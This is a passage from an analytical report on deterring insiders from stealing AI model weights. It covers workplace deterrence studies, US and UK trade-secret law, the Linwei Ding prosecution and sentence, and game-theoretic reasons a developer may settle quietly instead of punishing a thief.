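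Stealing weights to sell them is malicious in this sense, so Trang and Brendel's result gives some reason to expect sanctions to work better against theft than against careless rule-breaking. But the result comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways, and the behaviours involved were much less serious than stealing a frontier model.

Trang and Brendel also found no meaningful difference between studies that used hypothetical scenarios and studies that asked people about their actual conduct. But the reports of actual conduct usually came from the employees themselves, so both kinds of study could be wrong about behaviour even though their results agree.

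A meta-analysis by Cram and colleagues (2019) found that beliefs about the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment each had a medium effect on compliance, between 0.30 and 0.50. If these figures are read as correlations, each belief accounts for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation in compliance. The true effects may be smaller, since people who like to appear consistent will give matching answers about the rules and their own behaviour. Another meta-analysis, which also examined how quickly punishment follows, concluded that deterrence has no remarkable effect on compliance.

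The studies disagree partly because they covered different employees and different acts, and an average over all staff could hide differences between groups. Li and colleagues (2010) found that severe sanctions deterred employees with very weak personal objections to internet abuse, but made employees with moderate or strong objections less willing to comply. Jaeger and colleagues (2021) found that employees with a positive attitude to security rules followed them mainly because of their own norms, while those who disliked the rules but obeyed anyway responded to sanctions, and more to their severity than to their certainty.

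Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that researchers should examine the assumptions of deterrence theory before applying it to a new security setting. A threat cannot work, for example, on people who don't think the rule applies to what they are doing. Li and colleagues (2021) found that sanctions had a negligible influence on personal internet use at work, probably because employees expected no serious consequences for something so common. An AI developer's threats may also have little influence if its staff regularly copy small models to their own machines and nobody objects.

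### Certainty and severity compared

Daniel Nagin, first author on the call-centre experiment, has also written several reviews of research on criminal deterrence. They find stronger evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters crime than that the severity of the punishment does. Most workplace evidence shows the same pattern. In the 1983 survey, theft increased more with doubts about detection than with expectations of a mild reaction. Four of the information-security surveys in the online appendix, including one of nurses with access to patients' records, found an effect of certainty but no significant effect of severity. In two 2009 papers, Herath and Rao found that severity was associated with weaker intentions to comply.

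D'Arcy and colleagues found the reverse, but the contradiction may be smaller than it appears. Courts in many countries already impose long prison sentences for serious crimes, so studies of criminal severity often measure the effect of making long sentences longer. At work, punishment may range from nothing to dismissal. Moving from nothing to dismissal could matter a great deal even if moving from ten years in prison to fifteen does not. This would also fit the argument from discounting, in which the later years of a sentence add little deterrence.

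Harsher penalties therefore help a developer only up to a point. An insider who expects only a reprimand for copying weights would probably take the threat of dismissal and the loss of shares seriously. If the insider already expects to lose their career and go to prison, the developer is likely to gain more from raising the chance of detection than from making the penalty harsher. No workplace study has tested penalties that severe, so the evidence that detection matters more at that point comes from criminology.

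Several studies also suggest that detection and punishment depend on each other to deter misconduct. Zoghbi-Manrique-de-Lara and Olivares-Mesa (2010) found that monitoring deterred personal internet use only when combined with sanctions. Ugrin and Pearson (2013) found that either detection or the threat of dismissal could discourage employees from viewing pornography at work, but that discouraging personal email and social networking required both, along with active enforcement. Both studies relied on surveys, and their results fit the formula better than those of the 1983 survey.

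### Positive incentives

Monitoring and threats can also make staff less loyal. Khansa and colleagues (2018) found that internet monitoring reduced personal browsing but also reduced employees' loyalty, and Posey and colleagues (2011) reported more computer abuse where there was more monitoring. The second result comes from a survey at a single point in time, and companies with more abuse may monitor more in response. Developers should still take seriously the possibility that monitoring provokes abuse, because a resentful engineer can do more damage than a clerk could.

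Andrew Moore and colleagues, insider-threat researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that employers should give staff positive reasons to protect the organisation as well as threatening them. They recommend practices that make employees more engaged in their work, more connected to their colleagues and more confident that the organisation supports them. Their evidence came from a few incident cases and a small survey of organisations, in which stronger perceived support was associated with less insider misbehaviour. This evidence is suggestive at best, because an organisation that treats its staff well may also recruit more carefully, and a company that has just had an incident may treat its staff worse as a result.

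The call-centre experiment offers some independent support, since workers' responses to the audit rate were related to how they thought the company treated them. Liu and colleagues (2022) likewise found that expected punishment influenced employees with low commitment to their organisation more than committed ones. If committed staff follow the rules anyway, a developer that raises commitment has fewer people to deter. But these studies did not randomly assign how well workers were treated, so they cannot show that better treatment would reduce theft.

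The way staff are paid can also encourage misconduct. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* reports that, in another call-centre field experiment with more than 80 workers and over 6,500 calls to donors, paying workers according to their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also caused considerable cheating and sabotage. A developer that ranks its researchers against each other and rewards the winners might therefore increase misconduct while believing it had strengthened their incentives.

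Positive incentives seem most promising against grievances, which harsher penalties may worsen. They would do little to stop an employee who joined the company to spy on it, or whose relatives are in danger. They also work without anyone having to detect a breach or prove who did it, which is the weakest part of the threat of punishment. A developer can use both positive incentives and penalties, but its monitoring shouldn't undo the benefit of treating employees well.

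### From petty theft to model weights

The employees in these studies mostly took things worth a few dollars, and many did so repeatedly, whereas an insider might steal weights once in a career, for millions of dollars. The closest comparison in the 1983 survey is the theft of precious metals such as gold and platinum, which 1.8% of the manufacturing employees admitted, or about 27 people. The sociologists combined these thefts with lesser offences such as claiming pay for hours not worked, so their results don't show whether people who stole precious metals responded to risk in the same way as people who committed the lesser offences.

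Surveys are also poorly suited to studying rare offences. If one employee in a thousand attempted a major theft each year, a sample of 9,175 would include about nine of them, too few to compare the effects of certainty and severity of punishment even if they all answered honestly. Samples in information-security research are often much smaller, and asking several hundred office workers whether they would sell a trade secret mostly measures how they think they ought to answer.

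Skill may weaken deterrence further. D'Arcy and Hovav (2009) found that training programmes and computer monitoring deterred people less if they were good with computers. AI engineers know more about logs and access controls than almost any employee in these studies, and some of them built the systems that would be used to catch them. They may therefore think they are more likely to escape detection, whether or not they are right. They are harder to bluff but also quicker to recognise good controls, so real improvements in detection may deter them more than they would deter restaurant staff.

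Someone who steals only once also has less chance to learn from experience. A server who takes a little cash every week can find out whether the new software works and then stop. Someone planning to copy a model's weights once can't test detection this way, and must rely on the developer's announcements, what colleagues say, and known cases such as Linwei Ding's. The effect in the restaurants may have grown partly because servers learned from experience, in which case a developer would see less growth.

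Even if monitoring reduced theft as much at AI developers as it did in the restaurants, it would not be enough. In the earlier example, 100 people have access to weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting a theft in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt in ten years is about 63%. If monitoring cut attempts by 22%, as it cut identifiable theft in the restaurants, the chance would still be 54%. A 22% reduction is useful to a restaurant chain, which loses a little money to theft each week, but a developer can lose control of a model in one successful attempt. It therefore needs safeguards that stop the people whom monitoring doesn't deter.

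The evidence carries over better to some kinds of misuse. An employee who repeatedly uses a restricted model for forbidden purposes makes many small decisions, leaves a record each time and can learn from a warning, like a restaurant server who keeps cancelling bills. A developer could probably reduce such misuse, even with mild penalties, by announcing that it reviews those records and visibly acting on what it finds. This would be less likely to stop an employee who needs to misuse the model only once.

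## The sanctions a developer can impose and those only a court can

The harsher a sanction is, the less control a developer has over it. A developer can lock an insider's account within the hour and dismiss the person the same week. It has to persuade a judge to take the person's savings, and it has to get prosecutors to take the case and persuade a jury before the person can be sent to prison. The table lists the main sanctions on an insider in the United States, from mildest to harshest, with approximate times.

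| Sanction | Who decides | What they need | How soon | Cost to the offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Security staff | Suspicion | Minutes to hours | Small by itself |
| Dismissal | Managers, usually with lawyers | For most employees, no proof | Days to weeks | Pay until the next job |
| Loss of unvested shares | Usually automatic on leaving | Whatever the share plan requires | Same day as departure | Nothing to millions of dollars |
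| Civil suit and injunction | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Theft more likely than not | Days for an emergency order, years for damages | Legal fees, and up to everything the offender owns |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors, then a jury and a judge | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Years | A criminal record, a fine, prison, perhaps deportation |

### Access, dismissal and shares

Security staff can suspend an employee's access on suspicion because they can restore it if they are wrong. Google suspended Linwei Ding's access about an hour after hearing of his presentation to investors in Beijing, according to the account of his trial in The Wire China, a business magazine. Suspension mainly prevents further copying and does little to punish earlier copying.

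Most US employees work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A developer that suspects an engineer of copying weights therefore doesn't have to prove it, although laws against discrimination and retaliation still apply. Some people, mostly executives, have contracts that allow dismissal only for good cause. Under such contracts, California's Supreme Court held in *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), the employer need only reach a reasonable conclusion in good faith after an appropriate investigation, even if that conclusion turns out to be wrong. The chance of proof after detection is therefore close to 1 for dismissal.

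Dismissal can end some employees' right to stay in the United States as well as their pay. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual US work permit for foreign specialists, normally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

Developers pay senior staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Under a typical share plan, unvested shares lapse automatically when employment ends, so nobody has to decide separately to take them. California's Supreme Court upheld such a plan in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), in which a stockbroker who resigned lost restricted stock he had taken as part of his pay. However, California generally bars employers from taking back earned wages.

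All these sanctions work poorly against people who are about to leave, and several of the thieves US prosecutors have caught were leaving. Ding resigned three days before Google learned of his company. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car program, downloaded thousands of files in 2016 while preparing to leave, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Peter Kisang Kim took trade secrets before leaving the chipmaker Broadcom and consulted them at a Chinese start-up, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

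Someone who has decided to resign has already accepted losing the job, the access and the unvested shares, so threatening to take them away adds almost no deterrence. To deter that person, a developer needs a sanction that still applies after they leave. It can write forfeiture clauses that cover vested shares, or it can go to court.

### Penalties written into a contract

If a developer tried to create a harsher private sanction by having every employee agree to pay $200 million for copying weights, a US court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement against most of them. Contract law lets the parties set damages for a breach in advance, known as liquidated damages, but the amount must bear some relation to the harm. Section 1671 of California's Civil Code makes such a clause invalid if it was unreasonable under the circumstances when the parties signed. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift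 & Loan* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained that a sum is a penalty if it has no reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated.

The usual justification is that contract damages exist to compensate, while punishment belongs to the state, which has to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer that could collect far more than it had lost would also have a motive to catch its staff breaching their contracts.

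Judge Richard Posner described a drawback of the rule while applying it in *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985). Agreeing to a heavy penalty is a way to make a promise believable, and courts take that option away when they decline to enforce the penalty. A developer faces the same problem in making its threat believable. If lawyers can tell employees that the $200 million clause is void, it will deter only employees who don't seek legal advice.

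Model weights complicate the question because losing them might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could make a respectable case for a very large sum if an employee publishes its best model, but would struggle to justify the same sum if an employee kept some confidential notes. Setting a single figure for every breach makes the clause look like a penalty. Sums that rise with the harm would be legally safer, and would also give employees some reason not to go from a minor breach to a worse one.

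Google's employment agreement was more conventional. Staff promised to keep confidential information secret, use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies after leaving and avoid conflicting outside work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) in Ding's case. None of the promises prosecutors listed carries a stated penalty.

English law gives employers somewhat more room. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a detriment out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance, which can go beyond compensation. It upheld terms that could cost a businessman about $44 million in later payments because he had competed with the company he had just sold. But he was an experienced seller with his own lawyers, so an engineer in London who had signed a standard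 employment contract would have a stronger argument against a clause of that size.

### Suing the thief

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. To win, it must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that the company took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant acquired it by improper means or used or disclosed it without consent. Model weights fit the definition of a trade secret well, since a developer's lead depends on competitors not having them.

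The requirement of reasonable measures applies in criminal cases too, so punishment depends partly on the developer's everyday security. In the indictment, prosecutors described Google's guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and transfer logs at length. At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that many employees and contractors could open much of what he took, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, but a developer that lets half its staff read the weights still makes them easier to steal and gives the thief a defence.

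Within days, a judge can order a defendant to stop using or sharing the secret, and in extraordinary circumstances can have the material seized without warning. The Act does not let a judge bar someone from a new job merely because of what the person knows. An injunction is most useful while the thief holds the only stolen copy, because it does little to stop a buyer abroad who already has the file.

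Damages cover the developer's losses and any further gain to the thief. If the theft was wilful and malicious, a federal judge can add up to twice that amount as punishment, which the developer could not have written into the contract. Bankruptcy generally does not cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury. The Act gives immunity to employees who confidentially disclose a secret to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

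### The two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Section 1832 covers ordinary theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took the secret, intended it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Section 1831 covers theft by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one. Each count carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine under section 1832, and up to 15 years and $5 million under section 1831, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

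The economic element of section 1832 might be hard to prove against an employee who publishes weights on principle, because that employee may not mean to enrich anybody. Prosecutors could argue that everyone who downloads a free copy of an expensive model gains from it, and they could also bring charges under computer-crime law. No court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights in this way satisfies the economic element.

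A developer can refer a case to prosecutors, but it cannot call the case off once they have brought charges.

England relies even more heavily on a link to a foreign state. Under the National Security Act 2023, someone who obtains or discloses trade secrets for a foreign power faces up to 14 years in prison. England has no equivalent of section 1832, because its courts do not treat information as property that can be stolen. They settled this in *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the case of a student who took an exam paper to read the questions and meant to return it. If an engineer stole weights to found a company, prosecutors would have to charge fraud or computer misuse instead.

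### The case against Linwei Ding

Ding's prosecution is the fullest test so far of what US courts do to an insider who takes AI secrets. He joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its data centres. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. On 21 May he began uploading Google's files to a personal account. He first copied their text into a notes application and saved the notes as PDFs, which removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that he had transferred 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

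Google nearly caught Ding three weeks earlier than it did. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding was in China, and an intern was scanning his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work. Ding told the investigator that he had no other job, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. The Wire China reports that the investigator closed the case and Ding kept his access.

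He also used the time to download the stolen secrets from the cloud to his own computer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. A tip from outside the company then led Google to check his earlier activity. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house the next morning, a day before his flight to Beijing. If Google had waited another weekend to refer the case, he might have been out of prosecutors' reach.

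A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026 after deliberating for about three hours. Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss the espionage charges, ruling that section 1831 does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News Service. But on 20 August 2026 he overturned the seven espionage convictions because the evidence of intent was too weak.

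Ding's uploads ended in the spring of 2023, and his dealings with Chinese state bodies began that autumn. Chhabria found that no rational jury could infer from those dealings what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files. The download in December 2023 came after the dealings, but Chhabria did not think that prosecutors had presented it to the jury as a separate theft. If higher courts agree with him, section 1831 will be hard to use against an insider who copies weights and only later looks for a state buyer, unless prosecutors charge the later acts separately.

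On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding on the seven remaining counts. The table compares the prison term he imposed with those that were possible or proposed.

| | Prison term |
|---|---|
| Maximum for all 14 counts, served consecutively | 175 years |
| Maximum for the seven theft counts, served consecutively | 70 years |
| Maximum for one theft count | 10 years |
| Prosecutors' request | 70 months |
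| Guideline range cited by the judge | 0 to 6 months |
| Defence request | 3 months of home confinement |
| Sentence | 12 months minus one day |

The probation office had also recommended no more than six months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. The range was so low because federal guidelines tie the punishment for theft closely to the money lost. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he intended financial harm, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. Chhabria had called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

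Less than two weeks later, the judge called the offence a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint, and imposed a sentence above the sentencing range. He said a sentence without prison was hard to accept given the seriousness of the offence and the need to deter others. The sentence was still about a tenth of the maximum for a single count, and a sixth of what prosecutors wanted.

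Someone who stole weights might get a longer sentence. The sentencing guidelines allow a court to estimate loss from the cost of developing the stolen information, and a developer can show what it spent to train a model. A loss of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars would raise the sentencing range from months to years. The defence would argue that the developer still has its model and can keep selling access to it, so the sentence would depend heavily on whether the thief had sold or published the copy.

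Chhabria also ordered two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. NDTV Profit gives it as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. Ding is a permanent resident of the United States, so a sentence one day short of a year may matter more to him than either amount. US immigration law counts a theft offence with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to fight. The news reports do not give the judge's reason for choosing that length, and Ding's lawyers said he faced possible removal anyway.

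They also argued that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, and that this was enough to deter others. That is an advocate's claim, but it is plausible. For an engineer with twenty working years left, the lost income could be a far heavier penalty than a year in prison, and the conviction causes that loss whatever the sentence.

Ding's sentence makes prison look like a much smaller part of the threat than the statutory maximum suggests. The earlier example valued prison at $14 million, based on a seven-year term and an insider who would pay $2 million to avoid each year. If that insider expects to serve about one year, as Ding was sentenced to do, the expected sanction falls from about $3.7 million to $2.6 million, and the job and shares make up 93% of it. For an insider who is resigning anyway, losing the job and shares is no longer a deterrent, which leaves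 only the $180,000 expected cost of prison. These figures understate the threat because they leave out the damage that a conviction does to a career, but they still suggest that developers should not count on long prison terms to deter departing staff.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sentence came 32 months after Google discovered the main theft, and the courts could still change it in either direction.

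### When the state withdraws a sanction

Levandowski received a longer sentence than Ding but served none of it. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with 33 counts of trade-secret theft. He pleaded guilty to one, and they dropped the rest. He admitted taking an internal tracking document to benefit himself and Uber, and accepted that the theft had caused a loss of up to $1.5 million. In August 2020 Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution. Alsup called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen".

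The judge postponed the start of the prison term because of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 20 January 2021, his last day in office, President Donald Trump pardoned Levandowski. The White House announcement named well-known supporters of the pardon, including the investor Peter Thiel. Google had done everything a developer can to bring about a criminal sanction, but it could not stop the president from removing it. Pardons for trade-secret theft are rare, so most insiders should give the possibility little weight, though a senior researcher with wealthy, politically connected friends might reasonably give it more.

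A pardon does not cancel a private debt. In March 2020 a court had confirmed a $179 million arbitration award to Google against Levandowski, mainly over his conduct in leaving to compete with it and recruiting colleagues, and he filed for bankruptcy. Uber had agreed to cover some of his legal liabilities when it bought his company, but later denied owing him anything, and the parties eventually settled. When a thief joins a competitor, the competitor may pay the civil judgment against the thief, so a developer that wants the judgment to deter theft should expect a dispute over who pays it.

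Prosecutors can also drop a case. In July 2026 the Justice Department ended a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and its subsidiaries. It did so with prejudice, so it cannot bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Pangang is a company that no employer could discipline, so the case is weak evidence of how prosecutors treat individual engineers. It does show that a charge can stay open for 15 years without producing a sanction.

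Kim, the Broadcom engineer, pleaded guilty and received eight months. The longest comparable sentence was 46 months, given to Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole secrets about detecting nuclear missiles, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*. Ding, Kim and Levandowski, who took commercial technology, received between 8 and 18 months. Four cases that made the news cannot establish an average, and the US Sentencing Commission's records of all federal sentences would be much better for that. But insiders are more likely to have heard of these cases than to have read those records, so the cases may influence them more.

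### Sanctions on the people who receive the secrets

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department also sanctioned five companies connected with Ding: his start-up Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to Report's *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026). The measures may include freezing US assets and restricting access to banks, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Ding signed over 7% of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital.

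These sanctions required no jury, and they can reach companies that US courts could not easily try. If the sanctions make investors more careful about founders who advertise a former employer's technology, they reduce what a thief can hope to gain. But they will do little to deter a buyer with no US assets or customers, such as a foreign intelligence service.

A bill in Congress also targets foreign companies. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, and the House referred it to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. Despite its title, the bill mostly addresses extraction, in which an outsider sends a model many queries and uses the answers to train a rival model. It would have the State Department identify the foreign entities that do this and the networks that sell them fraudulent accounts.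 An employee who copies the weights from inside the company does not need to query the model, so prosecutors would still have to rely on the 1996 Act.

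## Why a developer may decline to punish after an incident

The harshest sanctions usually begin when a developer decides to sue the insider or refer the case to prosecutors. By then the theft has happened, and punishing the thief will not undo it. A penalty that was worth announcing may no longer be worth imposing, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrated the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never pay for dams. But once the houses exist, the dams are worth their cost. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

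The government in this example isn't short-sighted, since it weighs every future effect of its decision at the moment it decides. The trouble comes from people's expectations. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period model, the full effect of the later policy has two parts:

full effect = direct effect + effect on earlier decisions

The best plan for punishing insiders accounts for both the direct effect of punishment and the effect that expecting it has on insiders' decisions. After an incident, those decisions are in the past, so the developer has reason to consider only the direct effect, which is mostly legal bills and bad press.

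### The game, solved backwards

In the earlier example, a buyer offers an insider $5 million for the weights. The developer announces its $20 million sanction, and the insider then decides whether to steal the weights. The developer has a 40% chance of finding and proving a theft. If it does, it either punishes the insider publicly or settles quietly, letting the insider resign in return for a promise to delete the files.

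Suppose a settlement costs the insider $6 million in lost pay and shares. The theft costs the developer $100 million whatever it does next. Punishing the insider publicly costs the developer another $30 million and recovers $2 million. These figures are illustrative.

| Outcome | Developer | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | $0 | $0 |
| Theft that the developer doesn't find or can't prove | −$100 million | +$5 million |
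| Theft followed by punishment | −$128 million | −$15 million |
| Theft followed by a settlement | −$100 million | −$1 million |

Solving such a game starts with the last decision. A developer with proof of the theft loses $100 million if it settles and $128 million if it punishes, so it settles. The insider can predict this, so the expected sanction is only 0.4 × $6 million, or $2.4 million, and the theft is worth committing. If the insider were certain that the developer would punish, the expected sanction would be $8 million and the insider would not steal. The developer loses $100 million because it could not commit in advance to spending another $28 million on punishment, although a binding commitment would have deterred the theft and made that spending unnecessary.

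Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats of this kind from simple warnings. People who threaten to fight if attacked are only telling the other side what they would want to do anyway. A threat to do something one would rather not do deters only if the other side believes the threatener will have a reason to go through with it. The more certain the threatener is to carry out the threat, the less likely they are to have to do so.

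A threat of dismissal is mostly a warning in this sense. A developer wants to dismiss a proven thief for its own protection, so employees have good reason to believe that it will. Lawsuits and referrals to prosecutors are the sanctions a developer may regret having promised, and they account for $14 million of the $20 million in the example.

As before, the threat can deter the insider even if punishment isn't certain. The chance of punishment has to be above only about 46%, down from 62.5% when a cover-up cost the insider nothing, because even a settlement now costs the insider $6 million.

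### What punishing costs the developer

The $30 million in the example could include several costs. One is publicity, since customers, investors and regulators would learn from a public case that the developer lost control of its model or that its staff abused one. Only the publicity added by the case counts, though. If newspapers have already reported the theft, the developer gains little by keeping quiet, and failing to act may look worse than suing.

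A company may also gain from publicizing an incident. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused an unnamed former employee of sending more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, some of them on 2 June, his last day. OpenAI made the accusation on 14 October, in Apple's lawsuit against it over hardware secrets. Apple denies OpenAI's claims and says it found no OpenAI files on its servers. OpenAI may have discovered the copying late, so the four-month gap doesn't show that it deliberately kept quiet. But by October it had a reason to make the accusation publicly, because it was defending itself against a similar one.

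The same lawsuit illustrates how much a company may have to reveal in court. The judge gave Apple faster access to OpenAI's hiring and interview records and let Apple question three of its own former employees under oath sooner. OpenAI also agreed to forensic copying of devices belonging to 14 staff who may hold Apple data. OpenAI is the defendant, but a developer that sues an insider also has to answer requests for evidence.

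A prosecution must explain what the insider took and why it was valuable. At Linwei Ding's trial, prosecutors sorted Google's documents into seven categories of secrets about how the company designs, builds and connects its AI chips. Expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*.

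US judges can seal sensitive evidence, so a trial doesn't necessarily reveal secrets to competitors. Weights may also be easier to protect in court than design documents, because nobody needs to disclose the numbers to prove that someone copied them. The defence would still want to ask how the developer stored the weights and who had access to them.

A trial can expose embarrassing weaknesses in a developer's security. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent. Such claims would be more damaging to a developer that has assured governments its weights are secure than they were to Google. That developer might prefer to fix the weakness and say nothing.

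A developer may also want to keep the offender. If only a few people understand how to train its next model, dismissing one of them could delay the work by months, and a competitor might hire that person. Restaurant managers were reluctant to fire dishonest servers for a similar reason, even though servers are much easier to replace. This mainly protects people who misuse models and intend to stay, because the developer has already lost anyone who steals weights while leaving.

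A developer may decline to dismiss an employee because dismissed employees sometimes sue. Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, is suing the company for retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. He says xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, just before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on AI safety. His lawsuit doesn't concern theft or misuse, but a developer that dismissed a safety researcher for running a forbidden test on a model could face a similar claim, and a jury might believe the researcher.

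### Bargaining over a stolen copy

An insider who still holds the weights can threaten to publish them. Suppose publication would cost the developer another $100 million, and a settlement would reduce the chance of publication from 50% to 20%. The settlement is then worth $30 million to the developer. Punishing the insider means giving up the settlement, which adds that $30 million to the cost of punishment, raising it from $30 million to $60 million.

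If a developer agrees not to punish a thief in return for a promise to delete the stolen weights, it can't be sure that no copy remains. Ding signed a statement telling Google that he had deleted every copy, which was false. The developer can hold back its evidence for as long as the thief keeps quiet, which gives the thief some reason to honour the deal, but the thief can still come back with new demands. California law also makes it a crime to accept a reward for concealing a crime, which limits what a developer can openly promise.

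Bargaining also rewards people for stealing more. Someone who takes the developer's best model has far more to offer in exchange for leniency than someone who takes a few confidential notes. An insider who expects the developer to negotiate can therefore treat the stolen weights as protection against punishment. Schelling observed that the defence against extortion is to refuse to negotiate, or to be unable to. A kidnapper can't collect a ransom without reaching the victim's family. Similarly, a developer that has already referred the case to prosecutors can't bargain by offering to call off the charges.

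The table compares the reasons to settle.

| Reason to settle | Theft of weights | Misuse of a model | Does it grow with the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Applies | Applies | Yes, until the incident is too big to hide |
| Secrets exposed in court | Applies if the developer sues or refers the case | Seldom applies, since most cases end inside the company | Only slightly |
| Admitting weak security | Applies strongly | Applies if monitoring missed it for a long time | Yes |
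| Losing a valued researcher | Weak if the thief is leaving | Applies strongly | No, it depends on the person |
| Claims by the accused employee | Weak if the proof is clear | Applies strongly, because misuse can look like ordinary work | Only slightly |
| Bargaining over copies | Applies while the thief could still publish or sell | Doesn't apply, because the developer still holds the weights | Yes |

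The drawbacks of punishing that grow with the size of the incident mostly concern theft, so a developer may have the strongest reasons to settle after the thefts it most wanted to deter. A very large theft could reverse this. If the stolen weights appear on the internet, the developer no longer has a secret to protect or anything to gain by bargaining. The FBI may also open an investigation without a referral.

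### When reputation makes punishment worthwhile

A developer that settles may pay for it later, if other insiders hear that a theft ended in a quiet resignation. Let k be the cost of punishing, r what the developer recovers by it, q the chance that staff learn the outcome, and V the value of the future breaches that punishment prevents if they do. The developer punishes if

r + qV ≥ k

To continue the illustration, suppose k is $30 million, r is $2 million and V is $50 million. If the chance that staff learn the outcome is 0.8, the left-hand side is $42 million and the developer punishes. If the chance is 0.2, the left-hand side is $12 million and the developer settles. The two options break even when the chance is 0.56.

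The $50 million estimate is optimistic. In an earlier example, 100 people had access to the weights and the developer could expect one attempted theft per decade. Suppose every attempt succeeds and costs $100 million. A known punishment would have to halve the number of attempts to be worth $50 million over ten years, even before discounting for the delay. If it reduced attempts by 22%, as monitoring reduced theft in the restaurant study, V would be $22 million. The developer would then settle even if it knew that every employee would find out.

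Publicity affects both sides of the inequality. Schelling pointed out that people can stake their reputation on a position only if others will see both the original position and the final outcome. A developer that announces penalties but hides its cases shows only the position. It could raise q by telling its staff about each case, but news that reaches thousands of employees will probably reach journalists too, which would raise k.

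Punishing an insider also benefits competitors, whose employees read the same news. Google helped prosecute Ding, and after the verdict the FBI's San Francisco office praised its partnership with companies like Google, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Google gained nothing if the case deterred an engineer at OpenAI. A developer that considers only its own benefit will therefore punish less often than would be best for the industry.

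### The chain-store paradox

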